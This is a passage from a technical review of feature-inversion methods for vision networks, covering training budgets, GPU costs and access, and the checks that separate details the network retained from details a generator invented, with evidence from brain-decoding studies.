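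Methods that need less memory can run on cards that are cheaper to rent. Sarı lists an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, at $0.48 an hour, a quarter of the price of an A100. An INN fits on it easily. LoRA at 256 by 256 pixels probably does too, while full fine-tuning at 512 by 512 would come close to the card's memory limit.

Activations from early layers take up much more storage than those from late layers. The outputs of ResNet50's four blocks contain 1.5 million values per photograph, or 3 megabytes at two bytes per value. That comes to 206 gigabytes for the 68,410 training photographs used by Perera and colleagues. All of ImageNet would take 3.9 terabytes, or 257 gigabytes if only the last block's outputs were stored. Stable Diffusion's codes for the 68,410 photographs take about 2 gigabytes.

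### A budget for eight inverters

For example, comparing four layers in each of two networks requires training eight inverters. The table shows the published training times multiplied by eight, with no allowance for failed runs.

| Method | GPU-hours | Days on one GPU | Rental cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| INN, with an existing autoencoder | at most 192 (Titan X) | at most 8 | at most 190 |
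| Perera and colleagues | 448 (A100) | 19 | 870 |
| FeatInv | 720 to 960 (L40) | 30 to 40 | 1,150 to 1,540 |
| FIA-Flow, retrained | 824 (A100) | 34 | 1,600 |
| Perera and colleagues, with reflow | 888 (A100) | 37 | 1,720 |
| A new BigGAN for every inverter | 23,040 (V100) | 960 | 22,800 |

The costs use Sarı's median on-demand prices for November 2026, which are 1.94 dollars an hour for an A100 and 0.99 for a V100. The index doesn't list the Titan X or the L40, so the INN row uses the price of the newer and faster V100, and the FeatInv row uses the price of the related L40S, 1.60 dollars an hour. The cheapest L40 in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* on 14 November was 0.508 dollars an hour, which would reduce the FeatInv cost to between 370 and 490 dollars, but that price had risen by 90% within a week, so it is a poor basis for planning.

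The last row costs 22,800 dollars, far more than the others, mostly because it requires training a new generator for every layer. Reusing a generator avoids that expense.

The table is much less reliable for ranking the other methods. An A100 does far more work in an hour than a Titan X. The resolution is 128 by 128 pixels for the INN, 256 by 256 for FeatInv and 512 by 512 for Perera and colleagues. Nobody has tested all of these methods on the same layers and images. The published times also come mostly from one layer per network. An early layer is easier to invert but has a larger feature map, so training could take more or less time.

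A realistic budget also includes failed runs and sampling. The eight inverters can share most of their settings, so the budget can reasonably allow for five full failed runs in total instead of five per inverter. The method of Perera and colleagues then needs 13 runs, or 728 A100-hours, at $1,410. Sampling 10,000 images from each inverter at FeatInv's speed adds 96 GPU-hours, or about $150 at the L40S price. The total is around $1,560, nearly twice the figure in the table.

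Rental prices vary widely between providers. Sarı found the H200, a newer GPU, listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so a university that has to use one large provider could pay several times the median. Spot instances, which the provider can interrupt at any time, were typically 46% cheaper for GPUs of the A100's generation. They suit training inverters well, because training can resume from the last saved copy of the weights.

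GPUs may be unavailable even when the budget covers them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity was sold out for all GPU types in early 2026. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 57% of RTX 4090 listings. The status of some listings is unknown, so the true shares may be higher. Older and smaller cards therefore seem easier to find as well as cheaper.

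### Ways to save, and what they cost in quality

Reusing a decoder saves the most compute. Every INN for the same kind of picture can use one autoencoder, and every flow or diffusion inverter can start from the same Stable Diffusion model. However, none of the eight inverters can show details that its decoder's latent code can't represent.

The inverter may be reusable too. Neukirch and colleagues consider the need for a separate model for every network and layer a computational hurdle, and suggest, based on first experiments, that fine-tuning an existing inverter could help. They give no training times for this, so the saving is unknown. A fine-tuned inverter may also keep some behavior it learned for the previous layer if its training is too short. Training one of the eight inverters from scratch and comparing it with its fine-tuned version would test this in 56 A100-hours or less.

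Storing the activations once means that the network under study doesn't have to process the photographs again in every pass. This saves a lot of computation for a regression decoder that trains for 60 passes. It saves less for FeatInv, which makes only three passes, and running a ResNet50 takes little time compared with a training step of a diffusion model. Storing the activations also fixes how each photograph is cropped and mirrored, so training loses the variety of random crops and flips. For early layers, recomputing the activations is usually better than filling several hundred gigabytes of disk.

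Lowering the resolution reduces the computation in each training step. Stable Diffusion's latent code has 64 by 64 positions for a 512 by 512 pixel image, but only 32 by 32 for a 256 by 256 one. At the lower resolution, the convolutional layers need a quarter of the computation, and the layers that compare every position with every other need a sixteenth. If the number of steps stayed the same, Perera and colleagues' 56 A100-hours would fall to about 14.

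Low resolution loses fine detail, which can distort conclusions about the network. It may be why the BigGAN inverter's reconstructions so often changed class. A similar problem arises when a classifier takes images 384 pixels wide and the inverter produces images 256 pixels wide. Measuring feature distance then requires enlarging the reconstruction, and the missing texture makes the inverter look worse than it is.

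FIA-Flow's results with only 128 photographs suggest that training on few images works surprisingly well with a pretrained generator. Using fewer images reduces storage and preparation, but it saves GPU time only if the training run is also shorter. It also gives the inverter fewer examples from which to learn which different images produce similar activations. A small training set is therefore better for producing one good guess than for studying invariances, which the published scores hardly test.

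Using published checkpoints, the saved weights of trained models, avoids the compute needed for training. Teterwak and colleagues released their inverters, and Engstrom and colleagues released robust classifiers that work with a simple pixel search. But relying on checkpoints limits a study to the networks and layers that others chose. Even someone who plans to train a new model can first sample from a checkpoint and compute the scores to check that the evaluation works.

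With a very small budget, the best way to save compute is to train fewer inverters. Inverting two layers that are far apart, such as an early block and the last feature map, will usually show a clear difference. Neighbouring layers often differ by less than the inverters' error, so it makes sense to train inverters for the layers in between only if the first two results give a reason to examine them.

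### Who can afford this?

Most academic AI researchers seem to have enough hardware for the smaller budgets. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper on foundation models, large general-purpose models that others build on. The mean was 46, so a few very large projects raised the average.

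The eight inverters of Perera and colleagues would take just under five days on four A100s. FeatInv would take 7.5 to 10 days on four L40s, and training a new BigGAN each time would take 240 days on four V100s. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so the first two would fit within that time even with many failed runs.

These surveys probably make access look better than it is. Hao and colleagues surveyed only people who had already made a paper public, which excludes anyone who gave up for lack of GPUs. Most of the papers they collected were about language, and only 5.7% were about vision. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also covers language research, and found that the share of papers reporting a single GPU has declined, while papers reporting more than 32 remain rare. Only about 40% of papers at two of the main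 conferences state both the GPU model and the number of GPUs, so these trends describe only the papers that report their hardware.

Access also depends on the institution. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 86% of the universities it examined run their own computing cluster, compared with 21% of the universities of applied sciences, which focus more on teaching. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, and many of the GPUs are A100s. Some institutions reserve part of their hardware for particular research groups, so this average is a poor guide to what a new student can use.

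Renting doesn't help everyone, because 85% of the respondents in the survey cited by Allen and Taufer had no budget for cloud computing. They might be unable to afford even 870 dollars, although a single INN costs at most about 24 dollars. In the United States, the national ACCESS programme gives researchers computing time and quickly approves small requests for a first project. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding award ends in 2027. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of such national resources.

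Compute is no longer a serious barrier to reconstructing photographs of everyday objects for anyone with regular access to one modern GPU. It is still a serious barrier for people without a GPU or a cloud budget, and in fields that lack a good pretrained generator.

A pretrained generator may not suit a specialised field such as medical imaging. One trained on ordinary photographs may not produce a realistic X-ray of a healthy lung, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand scans may not be enough. Neukirch and colleagues tested FeatInv only on natural images. They suggest medical imaging for future work and warn that a suitable pretrained diffusion model might not be available for every application. Perera and colleagues also leave specialised fields to later work.

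A hospital group could train its own generator and reuse it. If this took as much computation as training a BigGAN, the generator would need 2,880 GPU-hours and eight INNs would need at most 192 more, for a total of about 3,000 dollars. Because the generator would take 94% of the hours, using small INNs would save little in the first study, but the savings would add up as later studies reused the generator.

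The number of available images could limit a project more than its budget does. The autoencoder for animal images learned from more than 200,000 pictures, and many medical collections are smaller. Older methods such as pixel search and regression decoders produce less realistic images, but they need no pretrained generator, so they are a sensible starting point when images are scarce.

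## Telling what the network kept from what the generator invented

A strong generator makes convincing images even when the activations contain little information about the photograph. Perera and colleagues came close to measuring this when they compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily with JPEG and retrained their inverter on the result. The compression lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but it degraded the reconstructions much more.

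| Score on ConvNeXt | Original activations | Compressed activations |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 20.78 | 16.78 |
| Segmentation score | 65.9% | 37.7% |
| FID | 4.19 | 10.28 |

A loss of 4 decibels means 2.5 times the squared error. But an FID of 10.28 is still far better than the 63.58 that FIA-Flow's predicted codes get from the original activations before correction. A viewer who saw only the reconstructions would probably make the mistake of trusting the set with the better FID.

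Kamitani and Shirakawa explain in *Phantom Evidence* (2026) why realism is such weak evidence. What matters is the ratio

Λ = P(looks convincing | faithful) / P(looks convincing | not faithful).

The odds that a realistic-looking reconstruction is faithful equal the odds before anyone saw it multiplied by Λ, which is the share of faithful reconstructions that look realistic divided by the share of unfaithful ones that do. In one example, 95% of faithful reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of unfaithful ones, because the diffusion model makes almost everything look realistic. Λ is then 1.06, so if half of all reconstructions are faithful, a realistic one has a 51% probability of being faithful. When realistic images were hard to make, few unfaithful reconstructions looked realistic, so realism was better evidence of faithfulness.

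### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

The best-documented case comes from neuroscience, where researchers use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at. The methods resemble inverters but start from brain activity instead of a network's activations. A regression model predicts image features from the scan, and a generator turns the features into a picture.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two diffusion-based decoders, StableDiffusionReconstruction (Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen). Both predict an autoencoder's code from a brain scan to get a rough image, then redraw it with a text-to-image model guided by predicted CLIP features. For comparison, the paper also tested iCNN, an older method that searches for an image whose activations in the classifier VGG19 match those predicted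 from the scan.

On the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), where both diffusion decoders were originally evaluated, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test pictures, and StableDiffusionReconstruction captured the content. Shirakawa and colleagues then retrained the decoders on Deeprecon, whose test photographs come from categories missing from its training set. The images still looked realistic but were mostly wrong. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the decoders produced something realistic. iCNN's images resembled the originals on both datasets.

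NSD is an easy test because its pictures fall into about 40 clusters that one word can describe, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the training and test sets share them. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster from the training set, often none of the predicted CLIP features pointed to that cluster. When they compared the predicted features with those of the correct test picture and all 8,859 training pictures, the correct picture was almost never the closest match.

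Part of the reason is mathematical. A linear regression of this kind always predicts a weighted sum of the features it saw in training,

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

and the scan only determines the weights m. Suppose the training set contains only red balls, (1, 0, 0), and green balls, (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has a blue value of 0, even for someone looking at a blue ball. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. More pictures don't help unless they are also more varied.

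The generators introduced errors. When the diffusion decoders were given a picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity, they still produced images with the right content but a different appearance, so better predictions could not fix this problem.

Shirakawa and colleagues removed the information from brain scans by shuffling the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) among the test pictures. They then followed Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure of generating five images per picture and showing the one most similar to the original. This gave convincing images even from the shuffled scans. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected images in this way.

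Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic reconstructions are largely classification into familiar categories, with invented details. The evidence is good but incomplete. The comparison of datasets is visual and uses one person from each, and Deeprecon has about 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in NSD. Having less data might explain some of the decline, though iCNN still worked with that amount, and it can't explain the results with shuffled scans. Kamitani, one of the researchers, also helped develop iCNN, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat the work.

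A literature search found no published reply from the developers of the two decoders. Much of the later work comes from the same laboratory. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) analyses the collapse mathematically and proposes sparse regression, in which each feature depends on only a few inputs. It also provides a way to measure, without using brain activity, how much the collapse limits a dataset.

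*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Koide-Majima and colleagues' decoder for imagined pictures. Using only the decoder's CLIP features produced images that looked quite different from the targets. A test that measured similarity in CLIP features, the same features the decoder had optimised, still matched about 75% of the images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. With pixel correlation, the result was near chance.

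In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review reconstructions of imagined pictures. They accept the earlier analysis but did not rerun the decoders. They applied a ten-item reporting checklist to ten studies, and none reported every item in a form that others could fully check.

Inverting a vision network is easier than decoding a brain because activations have no measurement noise and anyone can compute a million pairs of activations and photographs. Output dimension collapse should be a smaller problem as a result, except for inverters trained on few photographs or a narrow range of subjects. However, the generator can hide missing information just as well in both cases.

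### How an easy test misleads

The 75% came from pairwise identification, a common test in this field. It compares a reconstruction with its original and with one other test picture, and counts a success if the original is more similar.

Take 100 test images in 10 equal categories, and a decoder that recovers the category and nothing else. Each reconstruction meets 99 other pictures. It wins against all 90 from other categories and, by luck, against half of the 9 from its own:

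(90 + 4.5) / 99 = 95.5%.

A decoder that identifies only an image's category can get a score that looks excellent, even though it can't tell one dog from another. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that it would score 75% even with only two categories, given many images.

Two changes to the test show that the decoder recovers only the picture's category. If all the alternatives come from the same category as the original, the score falls to 50%, which is chance. If the decoder must instead pick the original from all 100 pictures, it is right 10% of the time, because it can only guess among the ten in that category.

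The harder test also provides far more evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that a faithful reconstruction picks out the original from 100 candidates 90% of the time and an unrelated image does so 1% of the time, so Λ, the ratio of these rates, is 90. Against a decoder that identifies the category, Λ is only 9, which is still much better than the 1.06 for realism.

### Seven checks on one detail

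Suppose a reconstruction shows a dog with a red collar. If the dog in the original photograph had no collar, the generator invented it. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) notes that PSNR, LPIPS and FID don't directly test for plausible but wrong details like this. If the dog did have a red collar, the layer may have kept that information or the generator may have guessed correctly, and the following checks can help tell which.

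**Resampling** means drawing many images from the same activations. If a dog's red collar appears in only some of them, the inverter couldn't determine it from the activations, and the layer may have discarded it. If every image has the collar, the layer may have kept it, or the generator may put red collars on all dogs. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that repeated samples can make an invented feature look certain. Drawing too few samples can also do this. If a fifth of the samples should lack the collar, five samples will all show it 33% of the time, and twenty samples about 1% of the time.

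Consistent output across runs is even weaker evidence of faithfulness if the decoder doesn't start from random noise. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) describes a brain decoder that starts from the encoded scan instead, and presents its consistency over four runs as a sign of faithfulness. Much of that consistency probably comes from not starting with noise.

Passing the reconstructed image back through the network helps check whether a detail, such as a dog's collar, came from the activations. If the image's activations clearly differ from the target, something in the image is wrong, and the collar is poor evidence of what the network kept. If they match, the collar is compatible with the target activations, but a layer that ignores collars would give the same match without one. Painting out the collar and running the network again tests for this. If the activations stay the same, the layer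 doesn't distinguish the two images, and the collar was the generator's guess.

To test whether a collar in a reconstructed image of a dog came from the activations, one can keep the same starting noise and decode the activations of a similar dog without a collar. If the collar disappears, the activations influence it, but if it remains, it probably comes from the noise or the generator. The second dog should be the same breed, because switching to an image of a bus would change nearly everything and reveal little about the collar. Zhang and colleagues also propose comparisons within a category for brain decoders.

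**Decoding with the activations removed** shows what the generator produces without them. A red collar on a reconstructed dog probably came from the activations if dogs generated this way almost never have one, but the collar means little if they often do. Setting all activations to zero is the simplest way to remove them, but the inverter was never trained on such an input and may fail for that reason alone. Shuffling each value among photographs, as in the brain experiment, keeps the values in their normal range. Giving the generator only the class name, as Neukirch and colleagues did, is a control that reliably produces dogs. Their class-prompted generator had an FID of about 29, similar to FeatInv with pooled activations.

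Controls should be selected the same way as the reconstructions. If an unrelated image resembles the original 20% of the time, the best of five unrelated images will do so 67% of the time, so a paper that shows the best of five reconstructions should compare it with the best of five controls.

One check is to repeat the reconstruction with an untrained network, which can give better images than a trained one. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), a pixel search on an untrained VGG produced better images after 100 steps than a search on the trained VGG after 2,000. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same advantage for untrained networks when a trained decoder produces the images.

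Random filters probably scramble an image without discarding much of it, while training likely makes a classifier drop what it doesn't need. If a detail such as a collar appears in reconstructions from both the trained and untrained networks, its presence isn't evidence that training caused the network to keep it. If it appears only with the untrained network, training removed it or made it harder to decode. If it appears only with the trained network, training probably helped to preserve it. The untrained network needs its own inverter, unless the reconstruction uses a pixel search.

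A second, independently trained inverter can help check whether the network kept a detail, such as a collar. If both inverters draw the collar, it is unlikely to be an accident of training, but the evidence that the network kept it is weak if only one does. Two inverters built on Stable Diffusion may invent the same details, so the second should use a different generator or none at all.

The choice of inversion method can change the conclusion about what a layer kept. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted VGG19, which has 19 layers, for three example images. Searching over pixels recovered the images reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. A generator not trained on photographs did so up to the 13th, and one trained on photographs up to the 15th. The generators may have recovered information that the pixel search missed, or invented details that the layers had lost. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*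 (2026) compares three similar methods on features predicted from brain waves and also finds that the choice affects how plausible and how accurate the images are.

**One test uses inputs unlike the training data.** A generator is unlikely to invent a red collar around a traffic cone, so if the reconstruction shows one, the information must have come from the activations. If it shows a plain cone or a dog, either the layer lost the collar or the inverter can't draw one on a cone. Training another inverter on such pictures helps to tell which, as with the rotated animals in the study by Teterwak and colleagues.

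### Do the images help people understand a network?

An image can pass all of these checks without helping people understand the network much. Researchers have tested this mainly for activation maximisation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict what would activate part of a network after seeing images that activate it strongly. With synthetic images, people were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did significantly better with ordinary photographs that also activated it strongly, and they were faster and more confident. The advantage held for both experts and lay people, and in most layers.

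*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) questions whether such synthetic images are reliable at all. Both papers are about images made to excite neurons, so they apply only indirectly to inversions.

The newer studies *VITAL* (2025) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025, 191 participants) also asked people to predict the activity of network units from synthetic images. A search found no study that tests whether inversions help people predict what a network will do. The four judges in the study by Teterwak and colleagues only chose the reconstruction closer to the original. Perera and colleagues list several scores under "human perception", but a computer calculates all of them.

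The most relevant human experiment used no generator. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise and adjusted its pixels to match the activations a photograph produced in a network. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They did well on images matched at early layers but were close to guessing on those matched at the latest layers, for all ten vision networks in the main experiments. The networks still recognised these images as easily as the photographs. Many looked like noise, although their activations usually matched those of the photographs very closely.

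*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that such images are unrecognisable when the search matches a single network. They can become recognisable when it matches the late layers of several networks at once, so much of their strangeness seems to come from quirks of individual networks.

An inverter with a strong generator shows only the matching images that look like photographs, so it hides quirks such as the network classifying noise as a dog. This is reasonable for finding out what a layer keeps about ordinary pictures, but it can give the false impression that the network processes images much as people do.

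A useful experiment would ask people to predict how a network reacts to a change, such as a recoloured collar. One group would see reconstructions, and another would see the real photographs whose activations are closest to the target. Borowski and colleagues' results make real photographs the baseline that reconstructions should outperform, and finding those photographs doesn't require a generator, which could invent details.
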